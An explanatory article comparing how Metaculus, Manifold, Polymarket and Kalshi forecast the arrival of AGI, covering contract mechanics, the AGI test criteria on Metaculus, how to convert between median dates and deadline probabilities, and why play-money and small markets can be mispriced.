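# How Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi forecast the arrival of AGI

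## The four platforms, and how to compare their numbers

Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are public websites where people forecast future events. All four have questions about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In mid-2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, meaning that forecasters collectively gave it a 50% chance of arriving by then. Kalshi traders gave OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a 45% chance of announcing AGI before 2030, and put the chance that at least one company would do so at 71%.

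It is hard to tell from those figures whether the two crowds disagree, because one figure is a date and the others are percentages. The events also differ, since a company can announce AGI regardless of what its system can do. The forecasters and their potential winnings are different too.

### Who runs the platforms, and who forecasts on them

Metaculus, the oldest of the four, opened in 2015. Its forecasters stake no money but earn points for accuracy, and some tournaments offer cash prizes. Metaculus (2022) announced that it had become a public benefit corporation, a type of American company with a public purpose written into its charter. By then its users had made over a million predictions, and the company had chosen AI as one of its four main subjects. The site combines individual forecasts into a "community prediction", which gives recent forecasts more weight, and nobody can gain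 more influence over it by spending money. About 1,900 people have forecast on the general-AI question, but there seems to be no published breakdown of who they are or how many work on AI.

Manifold opened in 2021. Its users buy and sell as they would on an exchange, but they use a play currency called mana (Ṁ), so a good forecast earns them more mana to trade with rather than dollars. Using play money also lets Manifold run without the federal licence that a dollar exchange needs. Its traders, like Metaculus's forecasters, are hard to describe because no profile of them has been published.

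Kalshi and Polymarket use real money and the same basic contract. A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price represents a probability. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) gives the example of a contract priced at 40 cents, which means a 40% chance. In an example on Kalshi's help pages, a trader who buys ten contracts for $5 either gains or loses $5, before fees.

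Kalshi was founded in 2018 and opened for trading in 2021. Its *Rulebook* (2024) describes a Delaware company under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and similar contracts. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) introduced Kalshi as novel because the government had agreed to treat a prediction market as investing, not gambling. Dozens of states now dispute that treatment for sports contracts, which have made up 80% of Kalshi's trading since July 2024. A federal appeals court sided with Kalshi in April 2026 (Grigera Naón, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*, 2026). In August another sided with Nevada and called the sports contracts gambling (CBS News, *Court hands U.S. states a win*, 2026). New Jersey then took its own case to the Supreme Court (NPR, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court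 to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*, 2026). In late October Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC had sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. The legal scholar Vladeck, in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026), counted three appeals courts split two to one and three petitions waiting at the Supreme Court. A defeat over sports would not in itself outlaw a contract on AGI, but it could shrink the exchange that lists one.

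Polymarket started in 2020 and runs on cryptocurrency. Polymarket's *Positions & Tokens* explains that each pair of one Yes token and one No token is backed by $1 of a crypto-dollar called pUSD, and the winning token can be redeemed for that dollar after the outcome. The CFTC does not supervise the main international site. A banner there, for example on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, sends American traders to a separate platform that the CFTC regulates, but Americans can reach the international site through a VPN. Most of the trading is on the international site, which handled $9 billion in April 2026, compared with $1.3 billion on the American platform. In July, PYMNTS's *CFTC Investigation of Polymarket Broadens Compliance Questions for Prediction Markets* (2026) described a reported new CFTC investigation of the company.

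Polymarket's trades are public, which makes its users the easiest to study. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed 11,989 accounts for six weeks in May and June 2026. The median account made 46 trades on ten days, and the average trade was worth $6.50. About a quarter of accounts made fewer than ten trades, while 11% made a thousand or more, and a third of those accounts lost over $1,000. *Electoral Predictions on Polymarket*, a study of the site's political markets, also found that activity was concentrated in a few accounts, with 12.6% of traders making exactly one trade. This concentration matters for reading a price, because a price depends on how much money people trade, while the Metaculus community prediction counts people. Pew drew its sample from ten high-volume events, and sports, politics and cryptocurrency account for nearly all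 of the site's volume, so the people who trade AGI contracts may be quite different.

Kalshi releases no such data, so the only evidence comes from polls of Americans. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,363 adults for the American Institute for Boys and Men's *Most Americans see prediction markets as more like gambling than investing* (2026) and found only 96 who had used any prediction market in the previous six months. Half of the 96 said they used them mainly for entertainment and 41% mainly to make money. FiftyPlusOne's *How Americans feel about prediction markets* breaks down the same poll and puts use of Kalshi at 3% of adults and of Polymarket at 1%. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Navigator Research's *Americans Oppose Unfair Prediction Markets Usage, Even if Few Are Following It*, which reports that 39% of men aged 18 to 34 use prediction markets. The two polls must have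 measured different things. Both found that young men are the heaviest users, which is about all the evidence shows about Kalshi's users. Neither poll reports separately on people who bet on AI.

### Dates and deadlines

Metaculus asks forecasters for a date in its main AGI question. Each forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates, and the site reports the median of the combined forecast and the range that holds the middle half of the probability. In mid-2026 that range ran from March 2028 to October 2036. In early 2025, 1.7% of the probability on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) fell after 25 December 2199.

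A deadline contract covers only whether an event will happen before a stated date. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet on AGI in this form, as do many Manifold users. One contract gives one probability, but a reader can estimate a median date from a ladder, which is a set of contracts on the same event with successive deadlines.

Suppose, with invented figures, that traders give an event 20% before 2028, 40% before 2030 and 60% before 2032. The 50% point must lie between the start of 2030 and the start of 2032. Since 50 is halfway from 40 to 60, and if the probability builds up evenly over those two years, the median falls halfway between them, at about the start of 2031. In general, if the last deadline below 50% is *t*₁ with probability *p*₁, and the first one above it is *t*₂ with probability *p*₂, then

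$$\text{median} = t_1 + (t_2 - t_1) \times \frac{50\% - p_1}{p_2 - p_1}$$

The even build-up is an assumption, and it matters more the wider the gap between deadlines.

The prices in real ladders are not always consistent. In 2025 Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* listed a series of yearly markets with 34% before 2028 and 52% before 2029, which gives a median in late November 2028. But the same series had 69% for both "before 2032" and "before 2033". Taken literally, those prices imply no chance of AGI first arriving during 2032, which presumably nobody believes. Each deadline is a separate market, so a mismatch like this is corrected only if a trader notices it and finds it worth correcting.

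Other ladders stop before they reach 50%. In early 2026 the market-analysis site Octagon AI showed Kalshi's contracts on OpenAI at 16% before 2027, 28% before 2028 and 48% before 2030. These prices put the median no earlier than 2030. They don't justify extending the line to a median of spring 2030, because the remaining two points might come in 2030, in 2045 or never, since OpenAI may never make the announcement.

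Converting a date forecast into a probability for a deadline is safer than the reverse, because a date forecast already includes a probability for every deadline. Metaculus's forecasters put 25% on dates up to 26 March 2028 and 50% on dates up to 8 November 2030. A straight line between those points gives about 42% before 2030. Kalshi's 45% for OpenAI is close to that, but the 71% for any company is much higher and needs explaining.

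Two similar percentages can refer to different events. Dune (2026), a data company, warned of this for contracts on large stock-market listings, which Kalshi and Polymarket settle on events a day or two apart. Each exchange's prices give a median only for its own event. Dune adds that the two exchanges have separate users and that nobody arbitrages between them by buying on the cheaper exchange and selling on the more expensive one, so a gap between their prices can last.

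### Mean against median

Metaculus reports a median date for AGI, while some markets report a mean, and the two can differ by many years. For example, if AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2031 or 2060, the median is 2031 and the mean is about 2040. If the last date were 2160 instead, the mean would rise to 2073 and the median would still be 2031.

AGI forecasts have this lopsided shape because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive centuries from now. In February 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten, one of Metaculus's AGI questions had a median of 2036, with the middle half of the forecast between 2029 and 2059 and a 10% chance that AGI would take more than a century. Every date in that last tenth is at least 85 years after the median, so that tenth alone makes the mean more than eight years later than it would be if those dates were at the median.

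Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question, including its criteria, but displays an "expected" year, which was 2036.38 at one reading. That year is a mean, so comparing it with Metaculus's median makes the two platforms appear to disagree more than they do. Rocket Drew reported in The Information that Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to come before or after 2036, which would make 2036 their median. If his figure came from a market that displays an expected year, their median was probably earlier.

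### The cost of tying up money

A price on a long contract can also be wrong because correcting it doesn't pay. Suppose a contract with 3.5 years to run concerns an event that everyone knows to be impossible, and that its Yes side trades at 13 cents. A trader can buy No for 87 cents and will certainly collect $1 at the end. But if safe savings earn 4% a year, 87 cents in the bank also grows to about $1 in 3.5 years. The trader gains nothing by betting, so the 13 cents can stand. With savings rate *r* and *T* years to run, the highest price that an impossible event can hold in this way is

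$$1 - \frac{1}{(1+r)^T}$$

The lost interest comes to just under 4 cents for a contract with one year left, and almost nothing near the deadline. Traders also face other obstacles. In February 2021, Polymarket's traders gave Donald Trump a 6% chance of being president again by 31 March, and seven weeks of lost interest would explain only half a cent of that price. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten tried to bet against it, but two days after he sent the money, the transfer was still stuck in a queue. He wondered whether everyone else had the same trouble.

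Kalshi removes most of the cost of waiting by paying interest on open bets. It launched the scheme at 4.05% a year and argued in the announcement that customers would no longer have to choose between a bank's interest and a trade. According to its help pages, the rate is now 3.50%, on both cash and open positions, for users in the United States whose balance averages at least $250 over the month. Someone whose whole account is $50 on an AGI contract therefore earns no interest, but larger traders, who have the money to move a price, do. If savings earn 4% and the position earns 3.5%, the 13 cents shrinks to less than 2.

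Polymarket pays 4%, which it says is meant to keep long-term prices accurate, but only on 13 political and geopolitical events, including American elections, whether several leaders stay in office, and a ceasefire in Ukraine. None of the 13 is an AGI market, so traders in AGI markets bear the full cost.

When an event might really happen, the cost of tying up money deters buyers of Yes as well as buyers of No, which leaves a range of prices that nobody has reason to correct. The table gives this range for a contract with 3.5 years left to run, about what the Kalshi contracts had in mid-2026. It assumes that traders agree on the true chance of the event and care only about their average return.

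| True chance | Prices that can stand, no interest on positions | Prices that can stand, 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 to 13 cents | 0 to 2 cents |
| 45% | 39 to 52 cents | 44 to 46 cents |
| 71% | 62 to 75 cents | 70 to 71 cents |

Tied-up money therefore inflates the price of long shots and can hold down the price of near-certainties, but it mostly makes mid-range prices less precise. It cannot raise a contract from 42% to 71%, even on an exchange that pays no interest.

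## Metaculus forecasts of when AI will pass a fixed list of tests

Metaculus has two long-running questions about the arrival of AGI. Each lists four tests, and the answer is the date when a single AI system can pass all of them, so forecasters don't have to decide what AGI is. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* has the easier list and was opened by a user named Anthony on 18 January 2020. The question with the harder list, about the first "general AI system", opened on 23 August 2020 and produced the November 2030 median.

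### The two lists

The tests for weakly general AI are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person:

- **A Turing test.** A judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The standard is the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest. According to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, a winning system has to convince the judges that the human is the AI.
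- **Winograd schemas.** These are sentences with a pronoun that only makes sense to a reader who knows something about the world. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader has to work out what "it" is. The pass mark is 90%.
- **The mathematics section of the SAT**, the American college admissions exam. The system reads images of the exam pages and has to reach the 75th percentile, which was a score of 600 in 2016. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
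- ***Montezuma's Revenge*.** In this Atari game the player goes long stretches without scoring, so a program learning by trial and error gets little feedback. Using only the screen and the standard controls, the system has to learn the game and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

The Loebner Prize stopped after 2019, as *On the Loebner Silver Prize* recounts, so somebody has to judge what would have won it. Metaculus's administrators say they have in mind an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.

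The general AI question replaces all four tests with harder ones, which "at least some humans" can pass:

- **A two-hour adversarial Turing test.** Participants can send text, images and audio files. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the humans and to unmask the machine.
- **Assembling a model car.** Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, the system has to build a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, without help.
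- **A knowledge test.** The dataset, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, has multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects. The system needs an average of 90%.
- **Interview-level programming problems** from a benchmark called APPS. The system has to solve 90% of them, and only its first answer to each counts.

Metaculus has loosened the knowledge test. An older wording required both a minimum average score and at least 75% in every subject, but the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* from March 2026 includes only the average requirement.

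Both questions require one "unified" system. For the general AI question, this means the system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on the knowledge test or name the parts of the car as it builds it. A chatbot connected to a separate robot controller doesn't qualify.

The general question can resolve in three ways. Somebody can demonstrate a system that passes all four tests, its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it would, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. The second route would let a company settle the question without a public demonstration, but its statement would have to be about these four tests, not just an announcement of "AGI". Under Metaculus' rules, the official date is when the public first heard about the system and its capabilities. Since that can be well before anyone rules on the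 question, a forecaster can sensibly leave some probability on dates that have already passed.

### Which tests AI has passed

| Question | Test | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Loebner-style Turing test | Arguably passed |
| Weakly general | Winograd schemas | Passed |
| Weakly general | SAT mathematics | Passed |
| Weakly general | *Montezuma's Revenge* | No known qualifying attempt |
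| General | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | No known qualifying attempt |
| General | Model car | No known qualifying attempt |
| General | Knowledge test | Passed |
| General | APPS programming problems | Probably within reach, no known qualifying score |

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four weak tests as passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He said OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. Three different systems don't satisfy the unity requirement, but current models can presumably pass all three tests.

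The Turing test result is the most debatable of the three. It comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an experiment in which participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. Cameron Jones, who ran the study, said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that with the right prompts models can show the "tone, directness, humor and fallibility" of people. Five minutes of text chat with ordinary participants is less demanding than a test with the well-informed judges that Metaculus's administrators described, and much less demanding than two hours with judges who are trying to expose the machine and can send it pictures and sound. In September 2026, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a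 long list of proposed tests of general intelligence. It found no Turing test evidence for Astra, only for earlier GPT models.

The *Montezuma's Revenge* test may remain unpassed mainly because nobody has made a serious attempt with a current model. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* tested OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that works a computer by looking at the screen, and found that it struggled with spatial relationships. Newer models are much better at finding their way around unfamiliar games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that come without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Steering a character past moving skulls is a different task, but these results suggest that a model would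 probably pass if a lab tried.

The model car looks harder. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes the nearest evidence, an Anthropic experiment with a four-legged robot. In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 could do none of the tasks by itself, and people working with it took 181 minutes to finish the set. By May 2026 Opus 4.7, working alone, finished all but one in under ten minutes. This is fast progress at controlling a robot, but the tasks didn't involve fitting small parts together, and the one Opus 4.7 failed was repositioning a ball.

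In 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model averaged above 90% on the knowledge test. Labs have moved on to harder programming tests and now rarely publish APPS scores, which is probably why a qualifying score is hard to find.

### The forecasts since 2020

The table gives each median, with the middle half of the forecast in brackets where it is known.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
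| 2020 | about 2050 | about 2070 |
| Around 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| End of 2024 | 11 December 2026 (Sep 2025 – Oct 2029) | 1 January 2032 (Jul 2027 – Apr 2043) |
| February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 (Oct 2026 – Apr 2038) |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (Dec 2025 – May 2030) | – |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (Oct 2028 – Jun 2045) |
| February 2026 | – | 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
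| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | February 2033 (Mar 2029 – Jun 2041) |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (Sep 2026 – Nov 2029) | 8 November 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) |
| Early December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 |

Only about 20 people had forecast on the weak question early on, when its median was 2050, and 747 had by the time the median reached January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. At the end of 2024, Metaculus counted 1,554 forecasters on the weak question and 1,437 on the general one.

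The general AI median moved 21 months earlier between December 2024 and February 2025, then drifted more than three years later, and was still in 2033 as late as June 2026. Over the next six months it moved earlier again, reversing almost all of that delay, and the newest Metaculus median is eleven days from the one in February 2025. That date, April 2030, was five years away then and is less than three and a half years away now, so forecasters now expect a much shorter wait.

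The weak question's median was about two years away at the end of 2024, and still about two years away in July 2025, October 2025 and June 2026. This is roughly what one would expect if forecasters thought an AI could pass the remaining test whenever somebody made the effort, and kept learning that nobody had. Only the latest reading differed, with a median about a year away.

### What the harder tests add

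These two questions make a good comparison because they differ in little except their tests. They use the same site, type of forecast and scoring, and have similar numbers of forecasters (about 1,800 and 1,900), though not exactly the same people. In the latest pair of forecasts, general AI arrives three years and two months after weakly general AI. The gap was about five years at the end of 2024 and more than five and a half in October 2025. Two dates that are both commonly called "Metaculus's AGI forecast" can therefore be several years apart because of their tests alone.

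In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029. The medians that month were October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI, which puts general AI about four years after the long Turing test. The comparison is rough because only 175 people had forecast on the Turing test. AI had already passed the knowledge test and was probably close to passing the programming test, so the model car test presumably accounts for most of the four-year gap.

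Part of the delay also comes from having to pass everything. If a system needs to pass tests 1 to 4, then for any date *t*

$$P(\text{all passed by } t) \le \min_i P(\text{test } i \text{ passed by } t)$$

so the median for the whole list can't be earlier than the median for its slowest test, and it is usually later. Suppose the Turing test and the car each had a 50% chance of falling by 2030, independently of each other. The chance of both would be 25%, and the median for the pair would lie after 2030.

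In the same Metaculus reading, forecasters on a third question expected 28.1 months to pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Adding this to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Adding medians like this isn't strictly valid, and only 357 people answered the third question. Still, the result is hard to explain unless some forecasters expect superintelligent AI to arrive before any AI has been shown building a toy Ferrari, one of the tests for general AI.

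### Are these dates for AGI?

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the general question is both too strict and not strict enough. It calls the question too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system might do most remote jobs years before it could assemble the car. The question does allow some flexibility, since it also accepts a "sufficiently similar" demonstration or a credible statement from the developer. Nearly everyone can handle objects, too, so leaving that skill out would make the definition narrower than human ability. The *Montezuma's Revenge* test is harder to defend on those grounds. If a model that can do research mathematics hasn't explored 24 rooms of an Atari game, this mostly shows that nobody has had a reason to make it try.

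80,000 Hours also finds the question too lenient, because none of the tests involves working on a long project or having a new scientific idea. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise describes the criteria as a lower bar than many definitions of AGI, and traders on Manifold give a 76% chance that the question will prove too weak. This objection was stronger a few years ago, when a system looked likely to pass the tests before it could do those other things. AI has since done them first. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. In April it could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours, which most forecasters had expected at the end of the year. A system that can also build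 the car will probably have these abilities already. The objection applies more to the weak question, because a developer could meet its single-system rule by fine-tuning one existing model on the SAT, Winograd schemas and the Atari game, without making the model any more general.

Metaculus forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI, as 80,000 Hours points out. The choice of forecasters can affect a forecast more than the choice of tests. In 2022, 33 superforecasters, people with excellent records on political events, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using what 80,000 Hours describes as the same definition. A year later Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts must explain some of the 18-year difference, but hardly all of it.

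Selection doesn't show which group was wrong, though, and the people interested in AI did better in Todd's scoring. He found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. He had himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Todd didn't score the Metaculus crowd, and forecasting benchmark results over a year or two is different from forecasting when AGI will arrive. But anyone who thinks Metaculus's median should be later because its forecasters are enthusiasts has to explain why the less enthusiastic groups did worse.

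### Scoring a question that can stay open until 2199

Metaculus scores a date forecast by how much probability it put near the date that turns out to be right. In its peer score, the site compares each forecaster with the others and averages the result over the life of the question. Apart from a scaling factor, the score is

$$\frac{1}{D}\int_{\text{days with a forecast}} \left[\ln f_t(x) - \overline{\ln g_t(x)}\right] dt$$

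Here *x* is the true date, *D* is how long the question was open, and *f*ₜ(*x*) is the probability density that the forecaster had on *x* at time *t*. The last term is the average of the same logarithm for everyone else. A forecaster with twice the others' typical density on the true date earns ln 2, about 0.69, for each day that this holds, and a forecaster with half their typical density loses the same amount. Because of the logarithm, forecasters get the best expected score by entering what they believe.

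The reward for doing so is small and comes late. If the weak question resolved at its median forecast of September 2027, it would have been open for about 7.6 years, and a forecaster who joined a year before the end could earn a score for only 13% of that time. Metaculus also uses spot scores, which count only the forecasts standing at one chosen moment. For the weak question that moment was 20 January 2020, two days after opening, so forecasters can't improve their spot scores by using anything learned about AI since then.

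The distant closing date matters less than it seems, because the question ends and Metaculus awards the points once a system passes. In July 2025 forecasters gave the weak question only a 1.5% chance of staying unresolved past 2200. They also have no money tied up while they wait, and they seem to keep their forecasts current, since the general AI median moved by almost three years in the second half of 2026.

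*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says platforms like Metaculus are well calibrated on short, well-specified questions, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It is unclear whether this calibration carries over to AGI, and neither question has resolved, so the forecasts can't yet be checked against a result.

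## Manifold's play-money markets on AGI

Any Manifold user can create a market, and that user usually decides the outcome, whereas administrators rule on Metaculus questions. Manifold therefore has many AGI markets with different definitions, and each price partly reflects how traders expect the person resolving the market to interpret its rules.

The biggest of these markets is Manifold's *AGI When?*, with about 1,100 traders. It asks for the year in which an AI can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test, and it supplies the date for the countdown clock on Manifold's AI page. Other definitions have drawn less interest:

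- Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* wants a single system that performs at expert level in at least five fields and can learn new tasks from minimal instruction. Ten traders put it at 50%.
- Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* relies on a large collection of tasks, each testing a specific mental ability that well-educated people often have.
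- Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says* leaves the definition to a yearly poll. Its six traders spread their probability almost evenly over the years from 2026 to 2035.

### RemNi's yearly markets

A user called RemNi opened a more systematic set of markets, with the same question for every year up to 2048. AGI here means AI that "can theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". The description lists abilities such as planning and abstract thought, and also requires the system to "learn quickly, and learn from experience". It doesn't list specific tests the system must pass, such as building a model car. For a market to resolve yes, somebody must create and publicly announce such a system before 1 January of the stated year.

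Manifold gave odds for the whole series in early April 2025, in *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, and again later that month. The newest odds for the next three deadlines come from its markets on AGI arriving before 2027, before 2028 and before 2029.

| AGI before | Early April 2025 | Later in April 2025 | Newest odds | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4% | 5% | 1.1% (November 2025) | 341 |
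| 2027 | 15% | 19% | 5% (February 2026) | 302 |
| 2028 | 25% | 34% | 15% (May 2026) | 305 |
| 2029 | 50% | 52% | 29% (April 2026) | 249 |
| 2030 | 58% | 65% | – | – |

The 2028 odds rose nine points within weeks, so small differences between these prices mean little. The fall over the following year is too big to dismiss in that way. Some of it is just the passage of time, because a forecaster who gave 5% before 2026 and 52% before 2029 should have revised the second figure once 2025 ended without AGI:

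$$\frac{52\% - 5\%}{100\% - 5\%} \approx 49\%$$

The market was at 29%. The same calculation gives 31% for 2028, but the actual figure was 15%. Traders had cut the odds by around half for other reasons.

One trader thought that excitement about OpenAI's o3 model had faded. Another pointed to a change in who would decide the outcome. RemNi had promised to stay close to the general consensus on what AGI means, but had deleted the account by spring 2025. That left the decision to Manifold's moderators, whom the trader expected to be "more conservative". This change can't explain much of the later fall, because the 2027 market was still at 18% in May 2025, after a moderator had announced that RemNi was gone.

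The moderators then had to work out what RemNi's description required. One of them, dreev, suggested using the same Turing test as *AGI When?*, but several traders objected that it had little to do with AGI. He also offered his own market, which asks when AI could replace a remote worker. A trader replied that this standard was too weak because an AI might do a programmer's job without being able to learn from experience. In his November 2025 notes on Manifold, dreev disclosed that he was betting heavily against AGI arriving in the next few years.

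That month another moderator tied the whole series to dreev's market. If AGI has not arrived by the deadline according to dreev's market, RemNi's market resolves No. If it has, the moderators still have to decide whether RemNi's wording is satisfied. A Yes resolution now requires both conditions to be met. In a hypothetical case, a 40% chance of meeting the first and a 75% chance of then meeting the second would give a price of 30%.

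Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, now the central market in the series, had only 40 traders in spring 2025. Its definition was unfinished, and dreev was warning people not to bet until it was finished, though he was betting in the market himself. He promised to explain his reasoning and to let someone else make the final decision if necessary. At least one trader still sold because they didn't want to bet on a judgement call.

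Despite all this, RemNi's markets were close to Metaculus by the spring of 2026. They put the chance of AGI before 2029 at 29%, and in June Metaculus's forecasters put the chance of general AI before March 2029 at 25%. Both figures predate the autumn's AI results. Metaculus's median has since moved almost three years earlier, so Manifold's odds have probably risen too.

### The Metaculus question, copied to Manifold

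Manifold's copy of the Metaculus general AI question uses the same definition as the original, unlike RemNi's markets, so it allows a more direct comparison of the two platforms. In April 2026, the copy's expected date was 2036.38, or mid-May 2036. Metaculus's median was September 2032 in March and February 2033 in June, so Manifold's date appeared to be about three and a half years later.

This gap comes mainly from comparing Manifold's mean with Metaculus's median. *AGI When?* also displays a mean, and its headline figure was once 2031 even though traders put the chance of AGI between 2025 and 2029 at 62%. By March 2026 the mean was 2036, which may be where The Information got its figure.

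Metaculus's June forecast can be turned into a rough mean. It put a quarter of the probability before March 2029, a quarter between then and February 2033, a quarter between then and June 2041, and the rest later. The midpoints of the first three periods are about 2027.8, 2031.1 and 2037.3. Suppose the last quarter averages 2060, with every date after 2100 counted as 2100. Then

$$\text{mean} \approx \frac{2027.8 + 2031.1 + 2037.3 + 2060}{4} \approx 2039$$

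That mean is six years later than the median, which is more than the gap between the two sites' dates. On this estimate, Manifold's date was two or three years earlier than Metaculus's. The 2060 average for the last quarter is a guess, but the mean would be as early as 2036.4 only if that quarter averaged 2049, eight years after it begins.

The Manifold market's range ends at 2100, which also makes its date earlier. Moving one percentage point of probability from 2200 to 2100 makes the mean one year earlier. In early 2025, the Metaculus forecast had 1.7% of its probability beyond 2199, so the cut-off could make Manifold's date nearly two years earlier. The cut-off therefore can't explain why the copy looked late.

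The small number of traders probably explains the remaining difference. Only 23 people had traded the copy, the same number as at an earlier reading, apparently from spring 2025, when its date was 2036.04. Since then, the copy's date had moved by four months, while the Metaculus median had moved by roughly three years. The rough mean of Metaculus's February 2025 forecast is 2036 or 2037, so the copy may have been about right when people last paid attention to it.

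Traders had little reason to return to the market. Even a trader who was certain of winning an even-odds bet that paid out in 2036 would earn only 7% a year, and the same mana could earn more on questions that settle next month, so an old forecast date can go uncorrected.

### A market with seven traders

The 76% chance that the Metaculus general question will prove too weak comes from a Manifold market in which seven traders had bet a total of Ṁ77 by April 2026. New users receive Ṁ1,000, so a single newcomer could have bet about thirteen times that total.

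After the Metaculus question resolves, the market's creator will also personally judge whether it feels right to call the winning system AGI. As a rough guide, the creator will consider whether any fundamental limitation keeps the system from tasks such as running a company or developing new medicines. If still unsure, the creator may poll some AI safety researchers and settle the market at a probability.

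Manifold's pricing makes small markets easy to move. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, describe the rule. Traders buy from an automated pool that holds *y* Yes shares and *n* No shares, and the price of Yes is

$$p = \frac{n}{n+y}$$

When someone spends *x* mana on Yes, the pool gains *x* Yes shares and *x* No shares. The buyer then receives enough Yes shares to return the product *y* × *n* to its old value. For example, the price is 50% in a pool with 100 shares of each kind. A Ṁ50 purchase first raises both holdings to 150. The buyer then receives 83 Yes shares, leaving 67, and the price becomes 150/217, or 69%. In a pool ten times as large, the same purchase would move the price only to 52%.

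Mispricing can also persist. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly divided 817 Manifold markets into three groups. They placed bets to raise prices by five percentage points in one group and lower them by five in another, and left the third alone as a control. Other traders undid part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. It faded more in markets with more traders and in those with a counterpart on another site.

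So the 76% is best read as the opinion of a few people who looked at the question and doubted it. They may well be right, but the figure is too imprecise for its second digit to be meaningful.

### Does play money make forecasts worse?

Most economists would expect real-money markets to be more accurate than play-money ones, since people with money at risk have more reason to be careful. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, tested this by comparing TradeSports, a real-money exchange, with NewsFutures, which used play money, on 208 American football games over 14 weeks of the 2003 season. For each game they took the last price before noon on game day.

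The favourites won 65.9% of the time on TradeSports and 66.8% on NewsFutures. Prices implied an average chance of 43.9% for the losing team on TradeSports and 43.6% on NewsFutures, a difference far smaller than its margin of error. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggested that two effects had cancelled out. Real money gives traders a stronger reason to look for information, but it also gives more weight to people who are rich for unrelated reasons, whereas the only way to get rich in play money is to forecast well. NewsFutures did offer some real incentive, however, because its richest players could bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars.

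For the 2022 American midterm elections, *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?* ranked Manifold above the real-money markets Polymarket and PredictIt, and Metaculus above all three. It estimated that similar results would have to recur 10 to 50 times before anyone could be confident in the ranking. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets*, by a Metaculus employee, compared 64 questions posted on both sites. Metaculus had a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.084, and Manifold had 0.107. Neither site used real money, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps that Metaculus had many more forecasters on these questions.

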